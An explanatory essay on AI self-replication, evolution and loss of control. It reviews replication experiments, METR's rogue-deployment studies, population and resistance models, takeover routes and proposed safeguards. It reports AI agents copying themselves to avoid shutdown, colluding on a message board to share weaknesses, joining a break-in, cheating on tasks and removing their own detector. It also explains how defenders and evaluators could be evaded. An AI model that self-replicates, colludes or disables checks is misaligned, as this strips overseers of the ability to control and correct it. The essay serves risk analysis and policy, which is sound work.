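Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents built on two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could already copy themselves. In a larger study three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 systems ten attempts each, and 11 of them copied themselves at least once.

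An attempt counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to new instructions. Larger models generally succeeded more often, with rates rising from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The researchers mainly used open models because an agent built on a closed model can't make an independent copy. The agent and its copy would both stop if the company switched off its servers.

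These results seem to conflict with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which found that their own, generally stronger models could complete only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the program around the model, which the companies had not described in enough detail for others to reproduce. Pan and colleagues' program prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked. They describe the program as general-purpose, with no special features for dangerous tasks.

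The set-up also made the task easier than a real escape. In the main test, the researchers told each system to copy itself and provided a target machine with basic software already installed. The original and the copy ran in isolated environments on the researchers' server. The systems had to work out the steps and solve problems, but they didn't have to earn money, and the trial ended when they reported that they had finished. The tests are good evidence that many open models can set up a working copy under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about the other three needs.

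It is also not entirely clear that the models copied themselves spontaneously. The larger study's main test, which produced the figure of 11 out of 32, explicitly prompted them to do so. Müller and colleagues cite the study as showing self-replication "without explicit prompting", but that describes an additional scenario, in which a system working on something else discovered that people intended to shut it down and then copied itself. Nine months after the study, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it knew of no evidence that models were attempting to replicate spontaneously.

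Models have nevertheless made unauthorised copies of themselves in tests, as Müller and colleagues noted in their July 2026 reply to Boudry.

### From one copy to a large population

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what could prevent a few escaped agents from becoming a large population. It found no decisive barrier to sufficiently competent agents raising money, obtaining chips or hiding from the authorities. For example, it estimated that capturing 5 per cent of the market for one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

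At the illustrative cost of $140,000 per copy per year, $300 million would pay for about 2,100 copies for a year. The number of agents could be much larger, because one running copy of a model can often handle many tasks at once.

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, running without the company's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model. A rogue deployment should be easier than surviving outside the company, because the company already has the weights and pays for the chips.

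According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the findings, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Another summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), says they could not adapt to a systematic shutdown after being discovered. This fits the RepliBench results, in which models were also better at starting than at persisting. But several stronger models have appeared since March.

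An AI agent might take extra computing power simply to finish a job, even if it has no wish to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and METR's agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

Even capable agents would not necessarily multiply, because a population grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express this as an equation, which can be simplified to:

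growth per round = κ × p − μ

The population of agents grows only when p is greater than μ / κ. Here p is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost in each round through shutdowns or lack of money.

Suppose that people remove 10 per cent of the agents in each round, and that each agent that succeeds adds two more. The population grows only if more than 5 per cent of agents succeed per round. If the agents work separately and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the population shrinks by 6 per cent a round, whatever its starting size.

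Cooperation changes this, because a larger group can share discoveries and divide the work. Suppose a lone agent still succeeds 2 per cent of the time, but each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 0.99. A group of eight then succeeds 4.9 per cent of the time and slowly shrinks, while a group of sixteen, whose agents are individually no more capable, succeeds 5.9 per cent of the time and grows.

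Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. The idea grew out of observations such as Allee and Bowen's 1932 finding that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. For AI, such a threshold means that a safety test of a few agents can't rule out growth in a larger group. AI agents have already cooperated in this way in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. They set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems and used it to share security weaknesses and coordinate unauthorised attacks. Crawley and Tanaka also describe the incident as an example of agents recruiting AI systems that were already running, which would enlarge a population without copying.

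Their model assumes that agents never run short of computers to use and that large groups are no easier to find than small ones, both of which favour growth. If the group of sixteen attracted more attention and lost 12 per cent of its members each round instead of 10, it would shrink too. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for experiments, not a forecast, and nobody yet knows the real values of its parameters for AI agents.

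### Whether the copies would evolve

A population of identical agents can grow without evolving, because selection has no differences to act on. They also share weaknesses, so a countermeasure that works on one should work on all of them in the same conditions.

Copies could pass on differences through the channels that supervised systems already use, such as notes, tools and weights. Notes and tools would probably vary most at first, because copies on different computers would save different lessons, and editing notes takes far less computing power than further training.

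Agents could also take in code from elsewhere, much as bacteria take in genes. Open Forum describes a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model could predict which functions it needs to spread and then find code that provides them.

An agent could move its notes and tools to a newer published model. Its lineage would then gain abilities a company developed, without having to evolve them.

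Variation doesn't guarantee steady improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* observes that most systems that try to improve themselves without outside help soon level off. An escaped lineage might likewise produce many variants that spread no better than the original.

How often useful variations arise matters as much as where they come from. Some engineered bacteria carry a genetic kill switch meant to stop them from surviving in the wild. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* explains that the chance of escape depends on how often mutations disable the switch and how large the population is. If a single gene controls the switch, mutants that escape are almost certain to appear once the bacteria are in a field.

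If one bacterium in a million had a broken switch, a population of a billion would contain about a thousand of them. If AI agents escaped a safeguard at the same rate, a population of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing at least one that had escaped. A small AI population would therefore adapt slowly through accidental errors. But agents can also change themselves deliberately. If one agent in a hundred found a way around the safeguard, the same population would contain about a hundred that had escaped.

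### Why imperfect containment could breed resistance

Müller and colleagues' comparison with antibiotics implies that trying to remove an evolving population can make it harder to remove. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria first, and the survivors pass on whatever protected them. In the passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that control of evolvable AI "will select for the capability to circumvent the control" unless it is completely effective.

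Suppose 1,000 agents have escaped, and ten of them have inherited notes that make them harder to detect. In each round, defenders remove 90 per cent of the ordinary agents but only 20 per cent of those with the notes. Each survivor then makes one copy of itself.

| Round | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 198 | 16 | 214 |
| 3 | 8 | 41 | 49 |
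| 5 | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

After three rounds, the defenders have reduced the population by 95 per cent, but by round 10 it is larger than it was at the start and their original method hardly works on it. If all 1,000 agents had been ordinary, the same method would have eliminated them in about five rounds. The argument therefore depends on inherited differences in how well agents survive the defenders' methods.

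Defenders might also succeed without perfect control. In this example, they could eliminate the resistant agents by removing more than half of them in each round, because the survivors could not replace the losses. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without protecting every person who received it, though Boudry points out that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated. Defenders would have the best chance of eliminating an escaped lineage early, while the agents were few and similar, and would do better to combine several different methods than to repeat one.

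### Boudry's comparison with computer viruses

Boudry agrees that people would probably find it very hard to eliminate AI systems that reproduced in the wild, but he denies that this would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been spreading for decades, and some change their own code to avoid detection. A new virus may have an advantage for a time, but defenders update their protection long before it infects every computer. He expects the same pattern with feral AI.

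Boudry also objects to Müller and colleagues' warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. The COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the selection of AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied in July that they agree about this difference, but had meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry's point still gives some reassurance about the first AI agents to escape, because they would not have a long history of selection for surviving in the wild.

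The comparison with viruses also supports Boudry's position in another way. An ordinary virus is a small program that can run unnoticed on almost any computer, while a capable language model needs a lot of memory and processing power. Far fewer machines could run it, and their owners would be more likely to notice the slower performance or higher bill. These obstacles will shrink if smaller models become more capable.

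But most computer viruses do not evolve. Those that change their code usually do so in ways their programmers planned, so their record shows how defenders cope with people who write new programs, not with a program that can investigate why it failed and try something else. An escaped agent also would not need to be cleverer than the people trying to stop it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence.

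### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Recent attacks partly test how well defences work against AI agents. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run.

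The agency also found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This supports Boudry, because defenders already know how to stop most such attacks. They also have AI to help them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the NCSC had said earlier in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

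Yet the attacks increased because many organisations had not taken the precautions that would have stopped them. Even protection that almost always works doesn't help a computer whose owner hasn't installed it. An escaped population of AI systems would need only enough unprotected computers to replace its losses, and it could keep producing new variants on them even if it couldn't get into well-protected networks.

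The NCSC is less confident than Boudry that defenders will keep up in the near future. David Chismon, one of its senior technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. After the two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned on 1 December that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

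None of this shows that AI systems are evolving in the wild, since people carried out the attacks the NCSC described in November, using AI as a tool. It also doesn't test the argument about resistance. Testing that would require tracking a population of agents over many rounds of removal. The NCSC found that the current attacks are "noisy", and so easy to detect, but warned that future hacking software might be stealthier. If agents were copying themselves without human help, defenders would tend to find and remove the noisiest copies first, leaving the quieter ones to multiply.

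## How loss of control over AI populations could reach all of humanity

An AI population that nobody could remove would threaten humanity only if it took something that people everywhere need, or left them permanently unable to decide their own future. Otherwise it might be just an expensive nuisance, as computer viruses have been for decades. Warnings about AI often don't explain how such a threat would come about. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

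Five routes come up most often. Some of them don't need AI systems to escape, or even to evolve.

| Route | What it assumes | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take energy, land and chips that people need | They can buy or seize these resources, and nobody cuts them off | Extinction |
| Obedient AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government | AI does almost all work better or more cheaply, and people don't organise against it in time | Permanent loss of control, then possibly extinction |
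| Machinery that maintains itself makes the Earth unlivable | It no longer needs people, and safeguards miss some of its harmful effects | Extinction |
| People and AI become parts of one evolving unit | Parents or companies pass AI systems on, and selection acts on the combination | Permanent loss of control |
| AI contributes to a nuclear war or a pandemic | It gains access to weapons or laboratories, or people use it to attack | Extinction |

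### Competition for energy, land and computing power

AI systems could crowd people out without being hostile. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that AI and humanity share resources, so an AI population that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert some that people need to survive. People have done the same to many animals by turning forests into farmland.

It is difficult to explain how the population would keep growing. Suppose escaped AI systems used 1 per cent of the world's electricity and doubled their use every year. If the supply stayed the same, they would use 64 per cent of it after six years and need more than the entire supply after seven. But each doubling would require more chips, buildings and power lines, and the owners of these would have to keep supplying systems that were stealing from them, even though utility companies can cut off electricity to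 those who steal it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials through ordinary markets. If a data centre can earn 50 cents from a kilowatt-hour and a household can afford to pay only 20 cents, the electricity goes to the data centre unless a government steps in. Entertainment might become almost free while food and heating became unaffordable.

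High prices alone wouldn't produce this result, because people own today's data centres, spend the profits and pay taxes on them. People would also have to lose their incomes and influence over governments. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how that could happen.

### Gradual disempowerment

In their view, large institutions serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Citizens can vote and customers can shop elsewhere, but companies and governments also depend on human work, which protects people even when nobody intends it to. If AI takes over the work, people lose this protection, even if no AI system escapes, deceives anyone or disobeys an order.

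The economy is the simplest case. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, consumer spending made up about 70 per cent of the US economy. Workers received about 60 per cent of the country's output as pay, a share that had barely changed in more than a century. People have money to spend mainly because they do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. If AI can do nearly everything more cheaply, workers have no other jobs to move to, and companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't.

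In an evolutionary account of culture, ideas and habits pass between people, and some spread better than others. The spread of harmful ones has always been limited, because an ideology that ruins its believers also loses them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could remove that limit, because ideas could then spread without human believers.

An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this, so in this case people kept control of the selection.

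Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Some oil states can neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order, but automated police and armies would remove that worry.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution tries to rescue a failing one, it can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if people lose their wages and the state supports them, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also use the money to lobby against restrictions.

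At first, people might stay prosperous but have less and less influence over what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, and extinction becomes possible.

Selection acts here on companies and countries more than on AI systems. The 2023 Scientific American opinion piece *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer do useful work. One country devotes itself to giving its people pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger, perhaps takes over the first, and may eventually dispense with its own people. The example assumes unrestrained competition. A treaty or a nuclear deterrent could let the more generous country survive for a long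 time.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such stories include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also push back, often early, because people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of losing work or power to AI could lead to strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI made anyone unnecessary.

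Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that restricting AI would mean giving up something valuable, so companies would have a reason to evade the restrictions and countries that didn't adopt them would gain an advantage. These incentives would make resistance difficult, but they don't justify leaving it out of the forecast. Resistance also wouldn't guarantee safety, since Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

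Resistance is more likely to work if it starts early. Strikes and tax refusal put pressure on companies and governments only while they need people's labor and money. People who wait until AI does most of the work will have lost both forms of pressure. The danger is therefore greatest if the early stages are pleasant enough that few people object.

### Machinery that no longer needs people

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a stronger claim, which they call substrate-needs convergence. They imagine machinery that mines materials, manufactures parts, and repairs and improves itself without human help. Its parts vary, and those that change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply become more common. They argue that over time the machinery makes the world more suitable for hardware, in ways that can kill people. For example, people need oxygen and moisture, but both corrode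 metal, and chip factories use toxic gases.

Landry and Ellen conclude that this drift would eventually be lethal whatever goals the designers gave the machines. In their view, no control system could detect and correct all the effects of something so complex.

The argument about selection is plausible and doesn't require any machine to want anything, but the argument about control is weaker. Safeguards only have to catch enough effects to keep the Earth livable, and some of the most dangerous changes, such as a fall in oxygen, would be slow and easy to measure. Computers can also copy designs almost without error, which gives selection less variation to work on. The safeguards could drift too, but the argument doesn't establish how fast any of this would happen, and a drift that took ten thousand years would be a very different problem from one that took fifty.

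Machines might also go elsewhere, though moving would take a lot of resources because the factories, mines and power stations are already here. Scientific American's article notes that machines don't need oxygen or organic food, and raises the hope that people could persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us.

### What dependence on people protects

Today's AI systems depend on people to run the chip factories, build the power stations and replace the parts that fail. This dependence gives people a way to stop an AI population. It also means that an AI population that destroyed humanity would soon break down.

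Lo and Zhao examine how much protection this gives. In their model, the growth of the human population in each generation is:

growth = g + e × (f × b − (1 − f) × h)

Here g is the growth without AI, f is the share of AI activity that helps people, b is the benefit of that activity, and h is the harm from the rest. The strength of AI's effect on people, e, rises as AI becomes more abundant.

If g is 0.1, b and h are both 0.5, and e has reached its maximum of 1, the human population shrinks unless at least 40 per cent of AI activity is helpful. If selection favoured a helpful share of only 20 per cent, growth would be 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.2. Because the model uses a logarithmic scale, the population would fall by about 18 per cent per generation. AI systems could therefore be helpful some of the time and still drive people to extinction.

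The decline in the human population limits itself if AI systems can't recover from a fault without human help. Fewer people can make fewer repairs, so later faults shrink the AI population and reduce the harm it does. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population then can't dwindle to zero, although it might not recover.

If AI can repair itself and outgrow people without their help, its need for them no longer acts as a check. A shrinking human population has less help to offer, so selection favours helpful AI even less, and the decline can speed up. A growing human population can have the opposite effect. In some cases, the outcome depends on when the faults occur.

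Lo and Zhao assume that AI activity that doesn't help people harms them. Their result would be less alarming if most of that activity were harmless. But the model clarifies the value of AI's dependence on people. An AI population that needs people has a reason to keep some of them alive, but not to leave them free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm. Dependence therefore protects people much better against extinction than against permanent loss of control.

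### A new major transition

According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry in 1995 listed eight "major transitions" in how life is organised, which they defined mainly as changes in how "information is stored and transmitted". They added that things that had reproduced independently before a transition could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. This happened when free-living microbes joined to form complex cells.

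Human language, the last item on the list, doesn't fit that pattern, and critics objected that the list mixed different kinds of events. Biologists have since focused on transitions in which individuals combine into a larger individual.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry subtitled their April 2026 paper *Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Rob Brooks, writing in Open Forum, summarises the trends they find suggestive of such a transition. AI systems are growing in size and complexity, new methods of development are reorganising how they process information, and teams of agents are making it less clear what counts as a single AI.

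Brooks replies that the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. He would call it a major transition if an entirely new realm of intelligent life appeared, or if people and machines formed a partnership that amounted to a new kind of individual.

His caution is justified, because agents that work in a team today can also run alone, and people decide whether to set up another team. The evidence would be much stronger if agents could multiply only as members of a team and successful teams produced more teams like themselves.

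Even a real major transition wouldn't have to be a catastrophe for existing life. Bacteria survived the arrival of animals, and some came to live in animals' guts. But many of the large animals that first appeared more than 500 million years ago left no descendants. So we can't infer from a major transition alone whether people would flourish, become dependent or die out.

### People and AI as one evolving unit

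Szathmáry warns that AI could replace or dominate people. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers another possibility, in which people and AI become parts of the same individual. He argues that this wouldn't require implanting computers in people. If society gave every child an AI assistant copied from the parents' assistants, both the child and the assistant would resemble the previous generation. Pairs that did well together would leave more descendants, so selection would act on the pair.

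An experiment with bacteria shows that an outside rule can start this kind of process. Rainey's colleagues put red and green bacteria into 60 small wells, where an equal mixture looked yellow. Every two days they discarded half of the wells and used each of the others to start two new ones. The faster-growing green bacteria took over completely when the researchers kept wells at random, but mixed communities survived all 35 rounds when they kept the yellowest wells. The two kinds of bacteria had no particular tendency to help each other at the start.

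Those 35 rounds took ten weeks. With human generations of 25 years, 35 rounds would take almost 900 years. Rainey thinks such a transition could begin soon, but selection among families would probably be too slow to be an urgent danger.

Companies could change much faster if AI let them reproduce. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes businesses that store their routines, knowledge and decision-making in an AI system and copy it to new places, where it recruits new people. Unlike ordinary businesses, which compete but don't usually have offspring, these would reproduce, and the market would favour those that produced the most successful copies. Employees would keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the AI's routines.

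Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control. Two microbes formed the first complex cells. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. People could likewise end up essential but subordinate to AI.

Michael Hochberg, who wrote a 2025 paper on the subject with Rainey, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he calls such a change neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening", because in past transitions the parts often lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable forms of life. The same statement describes a possible future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information, which would put us in the position of mitochondria in a cell. If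 people could never leave such a partnership or change its direction, they would have permanently lost control, even if everyone remained healthy and comfortable.

Growing reliance on AI doesn't show that humans and AI have begun to merge. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that members of a society can become unable to live without one another even though the society itself never reproduces. Similarly, a person may be unable to work without an AI assistant, but the two form an evolving unit only if new pairs inherit the traits of successful ones.

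### Parasites, frogs and mammoths

The parasites in Boudry's comparison rarely wipe out their hosts, because a parasite finds fewer hosts to infect as they become scarce and usually declines before they disappear.

Cancers that spread from one animal to another are a close comparison with AI, because they began inside the species they now harm. They affect dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. Each lineage started with one animal's own cells and has since evolved independently. The dog lineage has survived for a long time, and dogs are still common.

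But a parasite's decline protects its host only if the parasite has nowhere else to live. A fungus that infects many kinds of frog has driven some species extinct, partly because it survives in hardier ones. The comparison with parasites is therefore reassuring only while an AI population needs people for chips, power and repairs. If it could get these without people, it could survive their decline, as the fungus survives the decline of vulnerable frogs.

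An AI population that competed with people for resources wouldn't be a parasite. Human hunters could eat other things when they made mammoths scarce, so the scarcity did little to save the last herds. Boudry replies that feral AI, unlike those hunters, would have to compete with well-behaved AI.

This defence could fail if both kinds of AI have the same faults. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in 2026. If the defending systems had run on the same model, many of them might have joined in. Defenders built by different companies on different models would be less likely to fail together.

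Even perfectly loyal AI defenders wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because in that scenario obedient AI systems replace people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what it was told.

### Why killing everyone is hard

A disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million alive, more than the population of Britain. To cause extinction, an attack would have to reach people on remote islands, in shelters and at sea, or make recovery impossible for the survivors.

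The research organisation RAND examined several ways AI might do this in a 2025 report. According to ABC News, it concluded that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to be used, because the command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments gave AI a role in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, or if an AI broke into the command systems.

RAND also found that AI could transform the design of artificial pathogens. In its scenario, attackers would create new pathogens in a laboratory and release them in several places to infect large populations. People would oversee and carry out the attack, rather than an independent AI.

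These findings are a good reason to doubt that AI could suddenly kill everyone on its own, although AI has become much better at hacking since 2025. They apply less to an evolving AI population. Selection would rarely favour hunting down the last survivors, since this would take effort and produce no extra copies. Competition for resources, however, would continue for as long as the competitor remained. Survivors could rebuild after a war or a pandemic, but they might not be able to if they kept losing farmland and energy.

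### Whether only a fast takeover is dangerous

In Boudry's view, feral AI threatens humanity only if it improves itself too fast for anyone to respond. This is reasonable for an escaped population that people are trying to destroy, as long as they control the hardware, because they could fail many times and still cut off the electricity. But AI in general could threaten humanity without improving that fast, because speed is only one thing that can prevent a response. Gradual disempowerment would give people decades to act but weaken their ability and incentive to do so. A government might understand the danger and still allow the next step toward disempowerment because its economy or army would otherwise fall behind.

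Even if people choose to adopt each AI system, they can still lose control through a long series of such choices. Boudry's claim was about feral AI, and he could reply that this isn't evolution in the wild. That is a good reason to treat the two dangers separately, but they could also combine. A country that relied on AI for its food and power might be unable to shut down its networks to get rid of an escaped population.

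The evidence for the slow route is also weak. Oil states are a partial precedent for governments that neglect their citizens, but those governments still need people to staff them, and their populations haven't died out. No society has handed most of its work and decisions to machines, so nobody knows at what point people would stop the handover, or whether they could.

### How likely people think it is

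Müller and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how much AI endangers humanity's survival and about which dangers evolvable AI would add. Jedlička notes that the views of prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people.

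In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so these answers are rough impressions. Neither question was about evolution.

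Andrew Critch gave a much higher estimate in 2024, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He saw an "additional 50% chance" that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. His estimate is relevant to gradual disempowerment, but he was worried about automated industries that could sustain themselves without people, whether or not their AI systems had evolved.

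Hendrycks is unusual in having both argued from natural selection and estimated the probability of doom, which Tyler Cowen reported in April 2023 as above 80 per cent. His estimate predates most of the experiments and incidents that now bear on the question, so it shouldn't be treated as current.

A new estimate could be more useful if it gave separate probabilities for AI becoming able to maintain itself without people and for people losing control before then. Progress in robotics and chip manufacturing would be evidence about the first. Evidence about the second would come from how much companies and governments still depended on human work and whether people could still reverse their decisions.

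## Keeping the copying and selection of AI systems in human hands

Evolution needs copying, inheritance, variation and selection, so people could prevent or steer it by acting on any of the four. Müller and colleagues would require human approval for copying, treat altered versions of a model as genetic material, and change selection so that deceptive systems do worse. Boudry, their main critic, also supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. They therefore disagree mostly about how much further to go and how soon.

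### Limits on copying

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and his co-authors want a person to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy itself or move to a new machine. Rana and Singh turn this into two of their six conditions for releasing an agent: it must not acquire cloud computers on its own, and must not set itself up anywhere without supervision. Cloud companies could enforce much of this by requiring a named person to confirm each rental.

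The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research demands complete control, which is more than is strictly necessary. Suppose the approval process sometimes fails and ten unauthorised copies start running. If each copy makes an average of 0.5 new copies before somebody removes it, there will be only 20 copies in all, including the original ten (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). If the average is 0.9, the total is 100. The population can keep growing only if the average is above one.

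People don't have to prevent every unauthorised copy, but they have to keep the average number of new copies each one makes below one for every variant, including any that resist removal. A wide safety margin would help, and if the average rose from one escape to the next, that margin would be shrinking.

### Records of what agents inherit

The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would cover prompts, memories, tools and weights, as well as the models that score answers during training and the settings under which each agent runs. Developers would also sign each variant digitally, attaching a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the files. Computers could then refuse to run unsigned agents, and a developer could revoke a signature to stop every copy on those computers.

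Suppose a company discovers that one of its service agents has learned to give unjustified refunds. With good records, it can find every agent that inherited the same memory and restore an earlier version, instead of having to test its agents one by one. But records don't cover what agents pick up informally, such as advice in another agent's post. They also create a privacy problem, because an auditor would see any customers' personal details in an agent's memories.

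### Limits on self-modification

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes controls for agents that rewrite themselves. Developers first decide what an agent may never change. A coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills, but not to edit its security tests or extend its own permissions. Such a rule, if enforced, would have stopped an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine from removing its own detector. For any other change, an evaluator must test it and someone independent must authorise it before it takes effect, because a good test result is only evidence.

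This protection weakens if evaluators tend to miss the same harmful changes. If two evaluators each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent will get past both, but if the second evaluator is a copy of the first, the full 10 per cent will. Developers can check for this by planting many kinds of known fault and seeing whether the evaluators overlook the same ones.

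Some people want to limit recursive self-improvement itself. Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has urged countries to press companies to limit it immediately, until research has made it safe. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), civil society organisations ask governments to set a common threshold that independent experts can verify, and complain that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Any threshold will be hard to define, because AI already does much of the ordinary programming in AI research, and it isn't obvious when such help becomes self-improvement.

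### Changing what selection rewards

Hendrycks ends his paper with three recommendations. The first is more research on AI safety, which would help people find and remove unsafe agents. He compares safety methods to slices of Swiss cheese, which together can block the light if their holes are in different places. One method is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks an agent's planned actions and blocks the immoral ones, even when nobody is watching. But some companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to leave it out, because an agent without a conscience has more options.

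Hendrycks's second recommendation is to give AI systems no rights for the next several decades. A right not to be switched off would prevent people from selecting against a system, however badly it behaved. He also advises against building AI that can suffer, which would make withholding rights easier to defend. However, there is no agreed test for suffering in AI, so a company could build such a system without knowing it. A system can also gain protection without legal rights. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months because its users protested.

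Third, he wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures". This would remove much of the advantage that lets lax agents spread. Hendrycks points out that rival states have agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Checking an AI agreement could be harder, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware that can verify how chips are used, which could make a deal between China and the United States possible. He also says the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed on-site inspectors. Even so, Connor Martin says in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

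Like Boudry, Hendrycks would use AI systems against dangerous ones. He imagines a coalition of people and many AI systems that restrains any system seeking too much power. He warns that this would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AI members colluded against people.

The table lists who could check each measure and what would show that it was failing.

| Measure | Who could check it | How it could fail | Sign of failure |
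|---|---|---|---|
| Central control of all copying | An international authority | Some countries refuse to join, or copies are already in private hands | Unregistered copies turn up in use |
| Human approval for each copy and server | Cloud companies, using their rental records | An agent uses a stolen account | A model is running on machines that no named person rented |
| Lineage records | Outside auditors, who compare the records with running agents | Agents exchange advice outside the records | A new habit appears in agents with no recorded link |
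| Signed, revocable variants | The companies whose machines run the agents | Somebody uses a machine that ignores signatures | A revoked variant is still working |
| Tests before a change takes effect | An evaluator outside the developer | The evaluator has the same blind spots as the agent | Test results stay good while complaints rise |
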